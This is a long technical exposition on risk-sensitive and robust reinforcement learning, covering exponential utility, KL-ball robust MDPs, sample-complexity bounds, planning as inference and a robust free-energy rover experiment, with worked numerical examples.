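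The game also explains why caution fades under the total criterion and persists under the nested one. Relative entropy adds up over steps, so under the total criterion the adversary incurs the same penalty of θ per nat at every step. Later rewards count for less, so the adversary gains less from distorting later steps and distorts them less and less. The nested criterion discounts the penalty along with the rewards, which keeps late distortions worthwhile. In the two-step example, the adversary raises the chance of the bad outcome from 10% to 23% under the total criterion and to 45% under the nested one.

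An agent's behaviour may not reveal which preferences produced it. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz cite a 2010 model of household saving by Yulei Luo and Eric Young in which consumption and savings data aren't enough to distinguish the effects of risk sensitivity, robustness and the discount factor.

### Learning the values from experience

A reinforcement learning agent doesn't know the transition probabilities, so it has to estimate values from sampled transitions. The logarithm makes this harder than usual. If the agent replaces the average inside the logarithm with a single sampled next state, the logarithm and the exponential cancel, leaving the ordinary risk-neutral update, r + γV(s′).

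One solution is to learn the exponential itself. Let Q(s, a) be the certainty equivalent of the total reward from taking action a in state s, and let Z(s, a) = exp(βQ(s, a)). In an undiscounted task, Z equals exp(βr) times the average of Z at the next step, so one sample gives an unbiased estimate of it. But Z can quickly become too small or too large to store. For a total reward of 200, the exponential is about 10⁻⁸⁷ at β = −1, which a standard 32-bit floating-point format rounds to zero, and about 10⁸⁷ at β = +1, which exceeds the format's maximum.

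Granados and Pacheco (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic*, showed the effect on CartPole, a simulated task in which the agent balances a pole on a cart. They trained networks to output Z with β equal to −1, −0.1, 0.1 and 1, and only one setting led to an optimal policy. For negative β, the estimates and their gradients were almost zero, while for positive β they were orders of magnitude too large. In their corrected version, the network outputs log Z, and the algorithm rescales and clips the gradients. The agent then learned an optimal policy in all four settings. Because CartPole's dynamics are deterministic, this tests numerical stability rather than risk sensitivity, although the paper also reports risk-sensitive behaviour in simulated robot tasks. Clipping may weaken a cautious agent's response to its worst outcomes, since these produce the largest exponentials.

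Thoppe and colleagues learn Porteus's discounted version with tables instead of networks. One of their algorithms keeps a separate, faster-moving estimate of the average inside the logarithm. The other updates the exponential directly from single transitions, which takes less computation per step but makes the analysis harder. They prove that both converge to the nested solution.

Jonnalagadda, Namboori and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Expectation*, use the variational formula to avoid the logarithm. They train a second model q to predict the next state, and replace the logarithm with an average under q minus an entropy penalty. The replacement is exact if q is the tilted distribution, but their training rule fits q to the observed transitions, so q approaches the true probabilities instead. They show that in this limit the method is ordinary risk-neutral learning with the reward changed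 to βr − γH, where H is the entropy of the next state. Dividing by β = −λ to return to units of utility gives r + γH/λ, so a supposedly risk-averse agent would get a bonus for unpredictability. They bound the bias and report that their full algorithm captures different risk preferences in experiments, but the caution can't come from a fully trained q.

### How much data does caution require?

A generative model is a simulator that can sample the next state from any state and action. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi (2026) analyse a simple method that uses such a simulator. It draws the same number of samples for every state and action, estimates the transition probabilities from the counts, and solves the nested recursion as if the estimates were correct. Bahrami and colleagues' later work on offline learning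 instead assumes a fixed dataset that the agent can't extend.

The next table gives their bounds for rewards between 0 and 1, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. S and A are the numbers of states and actions, ε is the permitted error, and H = 1/(1 − γ) is the effective horizon. The bounds apply when ε is small, provided that λH is not also small.

| Task | Samples that suffice | Samples needed in the worst case |
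|---|---|---|
| Values, with a simulator | SA H² e^(λH) / (λ²ε²) | SA e^(λH) / (λ²ε²) |
| Policy, with a simulator | The same × min(S, H²) | SA e^(λH) / (λ²ε²) |
| Policy, with fixed data | SC H² e^(λH) / (dλ²ε²) | SC H e^(λH) / (λ²ε²) |

In the last row, C is large if the data rarely include the states and actions that the best policy uses. The number d is the share of discounted time that the best policy spends in its least visited state, so the upper bound is uninformative if that policy never visits one of the states.

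Mortensen and Talebi gave the lower bounds for a simulator, but their upper bounds contained e^(2λH). With λ = 0.5 and H = 10, the improvement reduces the exponential factor from about 22,000 to 148. The remaining gaps between the bounds are polynomial. A risk-neutral learner with a simulator needs about SAH³/ε² samples, with no exponential factor.

The exponential comes from rare outcomes that dominate the certainty equivalent. Future value lies between 0 and H, so exp(−λV) lies between e^(−λH) and 1. An event that destroys all future value counts e^(λH) times as much in the average of exp(−λV) as a perfect outcome. It can therefore make up half of that average even if its probability is only about e^(−λH), in which case the agent needs around e^(λH) samples to see it once. In the proof by Bahrami and colleagues, estimation is hardest at almost exactly this probability.

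With λ = 0.5 and H = 10, the critical probability is 0.67%. An event with this probability lowers the average future value by 0.07 but the certainty equivalent by 1.37, from 10 to 8.63. There is a 51% chance that the event never appears in 100 samples, and the agent then estimates the value as 10.

Better algorithms can't remove this factor in the worst case. At λ = 0.5, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the factor from 148 to about 5 × 10²¹, so a λ that works over short horizons may be impossible to learn with over long ones. A designer can keep the factor small by choosing λ no larger than about 1/H. The bounds describe the hardest MDPs, but problems without rare disasters may need far less data.

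The offline algorithm adds a second form of pessimism by subtracting a penalty from the estimated value of each action. The penalty shrinks as data on that action accumulate, and an action that never appears in the data gets a penalty of H, the largest possible value. This penalty protects against estimation error and applies even to a risk-seeking agent, whereas the caution due to λ remains regardless of how much data there is.

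### Choosing the risk-seeking sign on purpose

A positive β gives extra weight to good outcomes, which can help an agent learn tasks where it rarely succeeds. Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability p, earning 1 for success and 0 for failure. The objective is (1/β) log(1 + p(e^β − 1)), and its slope in p measures how much the agent gains from a small increase in p.

| β | Slope at p = 0.01 | Slope at p = 0.9 |
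|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.20 | 1.87 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 11.9 | 0.22 |

At β = 5, a small improvement on a task the agent almost never solves is worth over 50 times as much as the same improvement on one it usually solves. At β = −5, the improvement on the task it usually solves is worth more. Thoppe and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Jiang and colleagues, *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, as an application of exponential utility to language-model training.

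This use of a positive β makes most sense when the randomness comes from the agent's own attempts, because the agent can learn to repeat a lucky success. If the randomness comes from the environment, the same objective makes the agent overvalue gambles with a small chance of a large payoff. Risk seeking also has the same data problem, because the agent's value can depend just as heavily on a rare success it has yet to see. The simulator and offline bounds therefore hold for both signs of β, with |β| in place of λ.

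## How does an agent plan when every transition probability may be wrong?

Under nested exponential utility, an imagined adversary may change the agent's transition probabilities at a price. A robust Markov decision process (robust MDP) sets a hard limit on the change instead. The agent starts from a nominal model P⁰, which comes from data or a simulator. For every state s and action a, it allows for any next-state distribution P′ with

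KL(P′‖P⁰(·|s, a)) ≤ δ,

and it looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted reward under the worst distributions in these balls.

Planners usually estimate transition probabilities from limited data and then treat the estimates as exact, although small errors can seriously harm the resulting policy. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, independently developed the theory of planning with uncertain transition probabilities.

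### The robust Bellman equation

If the adversary can choose the error for each state and action separately, the value of each state satisfies

V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ min over P′ in the ball of E_P′[V(s′)] }.

Iyengar calls this separateness rectangularity, a term taken from Epstein and Schneider that describes the shape of the set of permitted models. If two unknown probabilities can each lie anywhere in an interval, the permitted pairs fill a rectangle, while a rule that links them excludes part of it. Under rectangularity, a distortion at one step doesn't limit the adversary's choices later. The adversary's best strategy is therefore always to make the next state as bad as possible on average, and the agent can plan backwards as usual.

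Robust value iteration solves the equation as follows:

1. Start with any guess V for the value of every state, such as zero.
2. For each state and action, find the worst expected value of the next state by maximising −θ log Σ P⁰(s′|s, a) exp(−V(s′)/θ) − θδ over θ ≥ 0.
3. Multiply this by γ and add r(s, a). The highest result over all actions is the new V(s).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the values barely change, then choose the best action in each state.

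Step 2 is the dual for a single gamble, and the agent can solve it by repeatedly halving an interval. For the running gamble with δ = 0.1, θ must lie between 0 and 100, where the upper limit is the range of the values divided by δ. At θ = 50, the tilted distribution is only 0.002 nats from P⁰, well below δ, so θ is too high. The next midpoints are 25, 12.5, 6.25 and 9.4. Only 6.25 is too low, and the search converges to 8.8.

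The nested exponential recursion uses the same logarithm but fixes a single θ for all states and actions, so it skips this search. Nilim and El Ghaoui, in the shorter *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, show that the search multiplies the running time by only a logarithmic factor. Each round of the iteration still multiplies the error in V by at most γ. In Iyengar's timings for random problems with 500 states and 10 actions, robust value iteration with a χ² approximation to the KL ball took about twice as long as ordinary value iteration.

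### One move and many moves

Suppose the gamble in the running example is now a choice between staying and moving. Staying keeps the agent in a state worth 8. Moving takes it to a state worth 10 with probability 0.9 and a state worth 0 with probability 0.1. As before, the robust agent switches to the sure option, staying, once δ reaches about 0.044, where the adversary can raise the probability of failure to 0.2.

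Iyengar sets the radius from data. After n observed transitions from a given state and action, 2n times the KL divergence of the true distribution from the estimated one approximately follows a chi-squared distribution, with one degree of freedom fewer than the number of possible next states. For a move with two outcomes, a ball that contains the true distribution with 95% confidence has a radius of about 1.92/n. If one move in ten has failed so far, the robust agent needs 44 observations before it will move, which gives a radius of about 0.044. With 100 possible next states, the radius is about 61.6/n, and reaching 0.044 takes roughly 1,400 observations.

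Now suppose the agent must make several moves in a row to reach the state worth 10, and each move has a nominal 10% chance of ending in the state worth 0. The next table gives the undiscounted value of the whole trip.

| Moves | Nominal model | δ = 0.01 | δ = 0.044 | δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.00 | 8.55 | 8.00 | 7.43 |
| 2 | 8.10 | 7.31 | 6.40 | 5.52 |
| 5 | 5.90 | 4.57 | 3.28 | 2.27 |
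| 10 | 3.49 | 2.09 | 1.07 | 0.51 |

The adversary lowers the chance of success by the same proportion at every move, so a small error per move becomes a large one over a long trip. In the single-move problem, the sure option is worth 8/9 of the move's nominal value. If the sure option is also worth 8/9 of the nominal value of longer trips, the agent with δ = 0.01 accepts only trips of one or two moves.

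Some of this caution comes from giving the adversary a new budget at every move. If a single budget of 0.1 nats covered the whole five-move trip, the trip would be worth 3.68 instead of 2.27.

Iyengar compared robust and ordinary policies on randomly generated problems in which the agent decides when to stop a process. With 95% confidence balls, the robust policy's value was about 15% lower than the ordinary policy's when the nominal model was correct, but more than 2.5 times as high in the worst case. The robust policy was optimized for the same kind of worst case used in this comparison, so the factor of 2.5 shows how fragile the ordinary policy can be, not how much a user should expect to gain. Iyengar calls these experiments preliminary and suggests that the two policies differ in only a few critical states.

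### When errors are linked

Errors at different steps often have a common cause, and a rectangular set does not account for this. Iyengar illustrates the problem with a version of Ellsberg's three-colour urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 blue or green ones. Someone draws a ball, tells the agent whether it is green, and later reveals its colour. A bet that pays 10 if the ball is red is worth 3.33, because a third of the balls are red.

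A planner that treats this bet as two steps can assign it a much lower value. Depending on the urn, the chance that the ball isn't green lies between 1/3 and 1, and so does the chance that it is red given that it isn't green. A rectangular adversary can choose 1/3 both times, so the bet is worth only 1.11. But no single urn allows both choices, because the first requires no blue balls and the second requires 60.

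Linking the errors would remove this pessimism but make planning much harder. The adversary's best choice at one state would then depend on its choices at the others, so the minimisation would no longer split into steps. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) notes that without restrictions on the set, even approximating the worst-case value of one fixed policy is NP-hard. A fast general method would therefore also solve a large class of problems that have no known fast solution. The best policy may also have to depend on the whole history.

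Planning is still manageable when the transition probabilities are partly linked. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) uses an example with two actions, where the first leads to a good state with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p. Suppose p can be anything from 0 to 1, the good state is worth 10, and the alternative is worth 0. If the adversary can choose p separately for each action, it makes both actions fail and every policy is worth 0. If it must use the same p for both, choosing between the actions with a fair coin is worth 5 whatever p is.

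Researchers call the first kind of set sa-rectangular. They call the second s-rectangular because the adversary's choices are separate only across states. *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty* (2024) notes that randomising never improves the worst case under sa-rectangular sets but can under s-rectangular ones. Randomised policies can be awkward in practice. Grand-Clément gives the example of medical treatment, where it may be hard to justify a random choice to practitioners.

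Looser kinds of rectangularity offer less than they seem to. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, Si and Wang, 2024) proves that s-rectangular and sa-rectangular sets are the only ones that dynamic programming can handle for every reward function. It also studies sets in which the adversary distorts a few shared factors and every transition is a mixture of them. Dynamic programming works for these sets when rewards don't depend on the next state, but linking the transitions then has no effect on any policy's worst-case value, which is the same as under the smallest rectangular set that contains the original one.

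The uncertainty sets that make the best use of limited data often aren't rectangular, as Li, Sutter and Kuhn (2023) point out in *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets*. Replacing such a set with a rectangular one makes planning faster, but the planner may then guard against combinations of errors that the data exclude.

### Can the model change between visits?

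A rectangular adversary may also choose a new distribution each time the agent returns to the same state and action. Iyengar considers this reasonable for road traffic, where conditions may have changed by the time a vehicle returns to a junction, but not for a fast data network, where a message can return before anything has changed. Nilim and El Ghaoui write that the game with a fixed but unknown model "seems to be hard to solve" over a finite horizon, and they use the game with a changing model as a pessimistic approximation. With discounting, the gap between the values of the two games shrinks geometrically as the horizon grows.

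Iyengar proves that the two assumptions give the same worst-case value when the horizon is infinite and the policy is stationary. The agent faces the same conditions each time it visits a state, so the adversary can't make the value any worse by varying its choice.

Iyengar adds that an agent facing a fixed model should not use a stationary policy, because it could learn about the model. When the uncertainty sets are sa-rectangular, learning can't improve the worst-case value. The adversary's worst choices together form one fixed model, and no policy does better under that model than the robust policy. But if the true model is less harmful, an agent that adapts can do much better than one that keeps following the robust policy. The robust objective doesn't measure this gain because it includes only the worst-case value.

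### The link to risk-sensitive planning

The game behind exponential utility, in which the adversary incurs a penalty of 1/λ per nat at each step, is also a kind of robust MDP. Osogami (2012), in *Robustness and risk-sensitivity in Markov decision processes*, proves the equivalence for total costs over a finite number of steps without discounting. (The printed formula has λ in place of 1/λ, which is a slip. At λ = 0.5 it would make a nat cost 0.5 instead of 2.)

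The equivalence holds for a penalty on model error, not for a KL ball, and the two can differ widely over several steps. At δ = 0.1, the matching penalty for a single move is θ = 8.8, and both adversaries raise the chance of failure to 26%. On the five-move trip, the adversary limited to a KL ball raises it to 26% at every move. The penalized adversary raises it to only 17% on the first move, when the rest of the trip is worth less than 10 and failure destroys less value, and reaches 26% only on the last move. The trip is worth 4.51 under the penalty and 2.27 under the KL ball.

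Osogami also finds that a different hard limit is equivalent to a form of risk aversion, though not the exponential kind. If the adversary can multiply each transition probability by at most 1/α, the agent chooses the same policy as if it knew the probabilities but averaged only the worst fraction α of the outcomes at each step. With α = 0.5, the adversary can raise the chance of failure in the single move from 10% to 20%, so the move is worth 8.

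### What learning costs

An agent that doesn't know the nominal model has to estimate it first. In the usual analysis, it samples from a simulator as before, puts a KL ball around each estimated distribution and runs robust value iteration. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent must find a policy whose worst-case value is within ε of the best possible.

An ordinary learner needs about SAH³/ε² samples, where H = 1/(1 − γ) is again the effective horizon. The first bounds for KL balls were far higher. The bound in *Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (Panaganti and Kalathil, 2021) has a factor that grows exponentially with H. Later work replaced this factor with one that depends on p_min, the smallest positive transition probability in the nominal model. *Distributionally Robust Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity*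 (Shi and Chi, 2022) proves a bound of this kind for learning from a fixed dataset. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexities of Divergence-Based S-Rectangular Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and Si, 2025) improves the rate and covers s-rectangular sets.

*Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (Wang, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) gives the best current bounds. The next table follows its comparison and leaves out constants and logarithms. The last column gives the number of samples per state and action, in multiples of 1/ε², for H = 10, p_min = 0.01, δ = 0.1 and 100 states.

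| Year | Sufficient number of samples | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | S²A H⁴ e^H / ε² | 2 × 10¹⁰ |
| 2022 | SA H⁴ / (p_min δ ε²) | 10⁷ |
| 2025 | SA H⁴ / (p_min ε²) | 10⁶ |
| 2026 | SA H³ (m + H√δ) / ε² | 7 × 10⁴ |
| Ordinary learning | SA H³ / ε² | 10³ |

In the 2026 bound, which holds for δ up to 1, m is the smallest of exp(2δ/p_min), 1 + 2√δ/p_min and 2/p_min.

The smallest probability matters because the adversary can turn a rare transition into a common one. It can't multiply any probability by more than 1/p_min, since the result would exceed one, and this cap lets the later bounds avoid the exponential factor. But the agent still has to see the rare transition, because the ball around an estimated distribution excludes any transition absent from the samples.

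Some of the older bounds also grow without limit as the radius δ shrinks to zero, even though the problem at δ = 0 is ordinary learning. This happens with the 2022 bound, and with the 2021 bound in the fuller form that *Distributionally Robust Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Large State Spaces* (2023) gives. Wang and colleagues remove this anomaly by relating the sampling error to the variance of future value under the worst-case transitions. They prove that the number of samples needed returns to the ordinary rate when δ is below both (1 − γ)² and p_min. At γ = 0.99, the radius can be at most 0.0001, which lets the adversary raise a 10% chance of failure to only 10.4% per step, although the effect builds up over a long horizon.

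With larger balls, robust learning is harder than ordinary learning. For δ between 1 − γ and log(1/p_min), Wang and colleagues prove that in the worst case any method needs at least

(SA H³/ε²) × max{1, Hδe^δ, δ²/(H p_min)}

samples, again without constants and logarithms. With H = 10 and p_min = 0.01, this is about 27 times the ordinary cost at δ = 1. At δ = 0.1, it is barely above the ordinary cost, while the upper bound is nearly 70 times higher, so the true cost at moderate radii is still unknown.

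### When the ball contains the worst path

Once δ reaches log(1/p_min), the adversary can make the worst possible next state certain after every action. The agent's plan then depends on which transitions are possible but not on how likely they are. The agent maximises the lowest total reward that could occur, a problem that Du, Wang and Huang (2022) call worst-path learning in *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*.

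This makes learning easier again. Wang and colleagues show that the agent needs about SA/p_min samples, whatever ε is, because it only has to see each possible transition once. With p_min = 0.01, that is on the order of 100 samples per state and action, and the threshold for δ is 4.6.

The resulting policy is usually too cautious to be useful. It treats a one-in-a-million chance of failure as a certainty, so it rejects any move that could end in a state worse than its sure option. Parts of a plan can become this cautious at a much smaller δ than the whole plan does. At δ = 1, the adversary can make the worst next state certain wherever that state's nominal probability is at least 37%.

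### Other kinds of ball

How many extra samples robust learning needs depends on how the designer measures model error. Shi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, found that with total-variation balls, robust learning never needs more samples than ordinary learning, up to constants and logarithms. It needs on the order of SAH²/ε² times the smaller of H and 1/δ. At H = 10 and δ = 0.5, this is a fifth of what ordinary learning needs. The adversary can always send the agent to the worst state with probability δ, which keeps the values of all states within about 1/δ of each other, so estimating them takes fewer samples.

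With χ² balls, the agent needs at least SAH³(1 + Hδ)/ε² samples, which can be far above the ordinary rate. Neither of these rates depends on p_min. The radii aren't comparable across the three measures, so a designer can't choose a measure by comparing sample counts at the same δ.

### If the truth lies outside the ball

All these sample bounds compare a policy's worst-case value with the best achievable one, where the worst case is taken over balls around the nominal model. If the real system lies outside the balls, the policy may do worse than its worst-case value, and more samples from the simulator won't reveal this because they only make the estimate of the simulator more precise.

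A ball whose radius is set by a confidence level can exclude the true distribution even when the data come from the real system. With 500 states, 10 actions and a 95% ball for each state-action pair, about 250 of the 5,000 balls will exclude the true distribution on average. For moves with two outcomes, 95% confidence in all 5,000 balls at once requires radii about five times as large, and the table of trips shows how quickly larger radii reduce the value of a long plan.

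A fixed θ still gives a guarantee outside a ball, but the guarantee weakens as model error grows. For the single move with δ = 0.1, it is 7.43 at the edge of the ball and falls by 8.8 for each further nat of model error. There is no guarantee if the real system allows a transition that the model rules out.

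## What happens when the agent and its environment have different temperatures?

The planners in the last two sections always pick the action with the highest value, so only the environment's inverse temperature matters. An agent with limited resources needs a second inverse temperature to describe its own choices. We write α for the agent's inverse temperature, which is positive, and still use β for the environment's, which can have either sign.

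### One action followed by one outcome

Ortega and Braun worked out the simplest case in 2011. The agent chooses an action a, starting from a default policy ρ(a), and an outcome s then follows with reference probability Q(s|a). The calculation runs backwards. The value of each action is

V(a) = (1/β) log Σ Q(s|a) exp(βU(a, s)),

where the sum is over outcomes, and the value of the whole decision is

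F = (1/α) log Σ ρ(a) exp(αV(a)),

where the sum is over actions. The agent takes action a with probability proportional to ρ(a) exp(αV(a)).

Ortega and colleagues match each familiar decision rule to a pair of α and β values. The next table applies the main pairs to the choice between the gamble from our running example and the sure 8, with a coin toss as the default policy.

| α | β | Kind of decision | Value of the gamble | Chance of taking it |
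|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0 | Expected utility | 9 | 100% |
| Very large | −0.5 | Risk-averse or robust | 4.49 | 0% |
| Very large | Very negative | Minimax | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 0 | Bounded, chance environment | 9 | 73% |
| 1 | 0.5 | Bounded, risk-seeking | 9.79 | 86% |
| 1 | −0.5 | Bounded, risk-averse | 4.49 | 3% |

The agent's preference reverses between the last two rows, which differ only in the sign of β. If the sure option were worth 9, the same as the gamble's average, the agent would prefer the gamble for any positive β and the sure option for any negative β, however close to zero. α only affects how reliably the agent picks the action it already values most, so changing it can't reverse a preference.

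Ortega and colleagues also extend their sampling procedure to two levels, so that the agent can choose without computing V(a). With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the agent tosses the coin to propose an action and simulates its outcome α/β = 2 times. Each simulated outcome passes with probability exp(β(U − 10)), and the agent keeps the action only if both pass. It keeps 81% of proposed gambles and 13.5% of proposed sure 8s, so 86% of the actions it keeps are gambles, as in the table.

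For negative β, they know of no efficient way to sample the quantity they need, so they invert the acceptance test by using the reciprocal of each outcome's weight. This fails because the average of reciprocals is not the reciprocal of the average. At β = −0.5, the inverted test accepts each outcome exactly as often as at β = +0.5, so the agent would take the gamble 86% of the time instead of 3%. A cautious planner therefore needs another way to find the value of each action.

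### Why planning by inference is too optimistic

A popular approach in machine learning treats planning as inference. The designer adds an imaginary event, "success", whose probability rises exponentially with the total reward. The agent then assumes that success has occurred and infers which actions probably led to it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that this approach is appealing because every advance in approximate inference becomes a candidate learning algorithm, and because the same model can recover someone's rewards from their behaviour.

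Assuming success changes the probabilities of whole histories, and a history contains chance events as well as actions. The same exponential multiplies both, so this is the two-level formula with β = α. The two logarithms then merge into one:

F = (1/α) log Σ ρ(a) Q(s|a) exp(αU(a, s)),

with the sum over both actions and outcomes. Nothing in this expression separates what the agent chooses from what merely happens to it. As Ortega and Braun put it, the agent considers the environment's move as if it were its own.

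The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) illustrates this "optimism bias" with a lottery. A ticket costs 1 and pays 20 with a probability of one in a million, so its average value is almost exactly −1. With α and β both equal to 1, the agent values the ticket at 5.19 and plans as if it had a 99.8% chance of winning. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) warns that such an agent might take extremely risky actions as long as a high reward has a non-zero probability.

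The usual correction is to hold the dynamics fixed. The agent looks for a distribution over histories that is close to the one implied by success but keeps the true starting state and transition probabilities. As *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (2018) explains, only the policy may vary. This amounts to setting β to zero and keeping α positive. The lottery ticket is then worth −1 again, and the method becomes maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which gives the agent a bonus for keeping its policy random. The correction changes nothing in a deterministic world, which has no chance events to distort.

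The correction makes the agent risk-neutral about chance events, which removes its optimism but doesn't add caution. The corrected agent also needs the true transition probabilities, but in practice it has only a model of them.

### The adversary behind a positive temperature

At β = 0 no imagined adversary changes the probabilities of events, but the agent's own positive temperature still implies the opponent who changes payoffs. Ortega and Lee derive this opponent by rewriting the penalty for leaving the default policy as a minimum over the costs C(a) that it subtracts from each action's payoff:

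−(1/α) KL(p‖ρ) = min over C of { Σ ρ(a) exp(αC(a)) − Σ p(a)C(a) } − (1/α)(1 + log α).

Here p is the agent's policy, and the exponential term is the adversary's penalty. Setting the derivative to zero gives the adversary's best reply,

C(a) = (1/α) log [p(a)/(αρ(a))].

In the coin-toss example with α = 1, the agent takes the gamble 73.1% of the time. The adversary subtracts log(0.731/0.5) = 0.38 from the gamble and, by the same formula, adds 0.62 to the sure 8. Both options are then worth 8.62, which is the free energy, so the agent is indifferent between them. Randomising protects the agent against an adversary that reacts to its policy. If the agent always took the gamble, the adversary could subtract log 2, or 0.69, leaving only 8.31.

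The variational formula also shows which changes in reward this defence covers. The agent's average payoff stays at or above its free energy for every list of costs with

Σ ρ(a) exp(αC(a)) ≤ 1.

The adversary can't lower one payoff within this set without raising another, and it can lower the payoff of an action a by at most (1/α) log(1/ρ(a)). A larger α makes the agent more decisive, but the agent can then withstand only smaller payoff changes.

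*Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (2022) extends the analysis to reinforcement learning and describes the set of reward changes for KL divergence and for a wider family of divergences. It interprets the worst-case change in terms of each action's advantage, or how much better the action is than the policy as a whole. In the example, the gamble's advantage is 9 − 8.62 = 0.38, which is the amount the adversary takes away.

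Robustness to changes in rewards is a poor substitute for robustness to changes in dynamics. The payoff-changing adversary responds only to how often the agent takes an action, so it treats a sure option and a gamble alike. If the sure option is worth 9, an agent with α = 1 and β = 0 takes each option half the time. At β = −0.5, it takes the gamble only about 1% of the time, because the gamble's value depends on a probability that could be wrong.

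Suppose the gamble actually fails half the time instead of 10% of the time, so its average payoff falls from 9 to 5. In a single decision, this is equivalent to cutting the reward by 4, far more than the 0.69 that the adversary could take away at α = 1. The agent with β = 0 still chooses the gamble 73% of the time instead of the sure 8, and it averages 5.8, less than the 6.5 it would average by choosing between them with a coin toss.

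### A planner with both parameters

Grau-Moya, Leibfried and colleagues (2016), in *Planning with Information-Processing Constraints and Model Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, built a planner that uses α for its policy and a signed β for its beliefs about the environment. The agent has a belief μ over possible sets of transition probabilities θ. It values an action as

V(s, a) = (1/β) log E_μ[exp(β E_θ[r + γF(s′)])],

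and then combines the actions using α, as before. The inner average over next states has no tilt. Only the belief about θ does, as with the unknown composition of Ellsberg's box B. The planner solves the equations by value iteration, which converges for either sign of β.

When α is very large, the planner's behavior depends on β. If β is near zero, it is an ordinary Bayesian planner, and if β is very negative, it prepares for the worst transition probabilities its belief allows.

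They tested the planner in a simulated grid world. The agent earned 1 for reaching a goal, lost 1 for falling into a hole and lost 0.01 for each ordinary step. Some squares were "chance tiles", which pushed the agent to a neighbouring square with unknown probabilities. With γ = 0.9 and a uniform belief about the chance tiles, the agent preferred the following routes.

| | β = −400 | β = 400 |
|---|---|---|
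| α = 3 | Broad upper corridor | Broad lower corridor |
| α = 11 | Narrow upper corridor | Narrow lower corridor |

The sign of β determined whether the agent went through the chance tiles, which lay on the lower routes, and α determined whether it used a narrow corridor. An agent with a low α often steps at random, which in a narrow corridor can land it in a hole. The agent's plan thus accounts for its own imprecision through α and for its ignorance of the world through β.

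A β of ±400 is extreme for rewards of this size. If a chance tile has two neighbours whose values differ by 1, the pessimist's average probability of landing on the worse one rises from 50% to 99.75%. In the friendly and unfriendly test worlds, each chance tile sent the agent to one particular neighbour with probability 0.999. These tests therefore show how the planner behaves when the world is almost exactly as good or as bad as it assumes, but not how the planner handles milder errors.

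In a second experiment, the agent updated its belief each time it entered a chance tile, then replanned. Grau-Moya and colleagues compared β = 0.2, 5 and 20 at α = 12, and α = 5, 8 and 12 at β = 0.2, over 300 steps. A lower α made the agent explore more but could reduce its long-run reward, because its policy stayed random. A higher β also led to exploration, but the most optimistic agents sometimes persisted with bad policies, and early on the agent with the lowest β did better. β no longer has any influence once the agent knows the transition probabilities.

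All these values of β are positive, so the experiment doesn't test how a pessimist learns. A pessimist could take a long time to learn about the chance tiles, because it avoids them and can learn about them only by entering them. A finite α would help a little, because the agent's random steps would occasionally take it onto a chance tile.

### DR-FREE and the rover experiment

In *Distributionally Robust Free Energy Principle for Decision-Making*, Shafiei, Jesawada and colleagues (2025) combine a random policy with a KL ball around the agent's model, in a system called DR-FREE. They note that maximum-entropy learning can also give some robustness to errors in the dynamics, but that it has to train on a different, more pessimistic reward to maximise a given reward robustly. DR-FREE instead sets the permitted errors directly, through a radius δ that can vary with the state and action.

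The agent also has a target distribution q for its next state, which can describe where it wants to be. For each action, an adversary chooses the distribution P in the KL ball that maximises KL(P‖q) plus the expected cost. The agent then lowers each action's probability exponentially in this worst-case total, with its own inverse temperature fixed at 1. The environment has no single β because, as with any KL ball, the matching penalty differs between actions.

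The adversary's problem is still manageable, though it looks harder than the earlier ones because its objective now includes KL(P‖q). This term equals KL(P‖P⁰) plus the average of log(P⁰/q) under P, where P⁰ is the agent's model. The first part is at most δ. The rest of the objective is an ordinary expected cost, so the agent can find the worst case by searching over one number, as in robust value iteration. The worst-case total is δ plus the highest expected cost inside the ball.

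In the main experiment, small wheeled rovers had to cross a 3 m by 2 m arena without hitting obstacles. The researchers trained the rover's model on deliberately corrupted data, adding a tenth of the rover's current position to each recorded next position. For a rover 1 m from the centre, the error is 10 cm, while the rover moves less than 1 cm per time step even at its top speed of 0.2 m/s. DR-FREE chose each action without planning further ahead.

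With DR-FREE, the rover reached its goal in every simulated run, whichever training stage its model came from. It also succeeded on a physical rover, taking about 0.22 seconds per computation. A comparison agent that used the same model without allowing for error crashed unless the shortest path was clear, and planning several steps ahead did not help. With a correct model, the rover completed the task even with δ = 0, which supports the view that model error caused the crashes. Shafiei and colleagues explain that the comparison agent's incentive to reach the goal outweighed its penalty for hitting obstacles, so a different balance between the two might have prevented some crashes.

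The comparison with MaxDiff, a recent method that generalises maximum-entropy learning, is less clear-cut. MaxDiff's success rate from 12 starting positions ranged from about 25% to 100%, depending on its settings. The direct comparison used a planning horizon of two steps, where MaxDiff did worst. At that horizon, DR-FREE succeeded consistently, while MaxDiff again succeeded only when it had a clear path.

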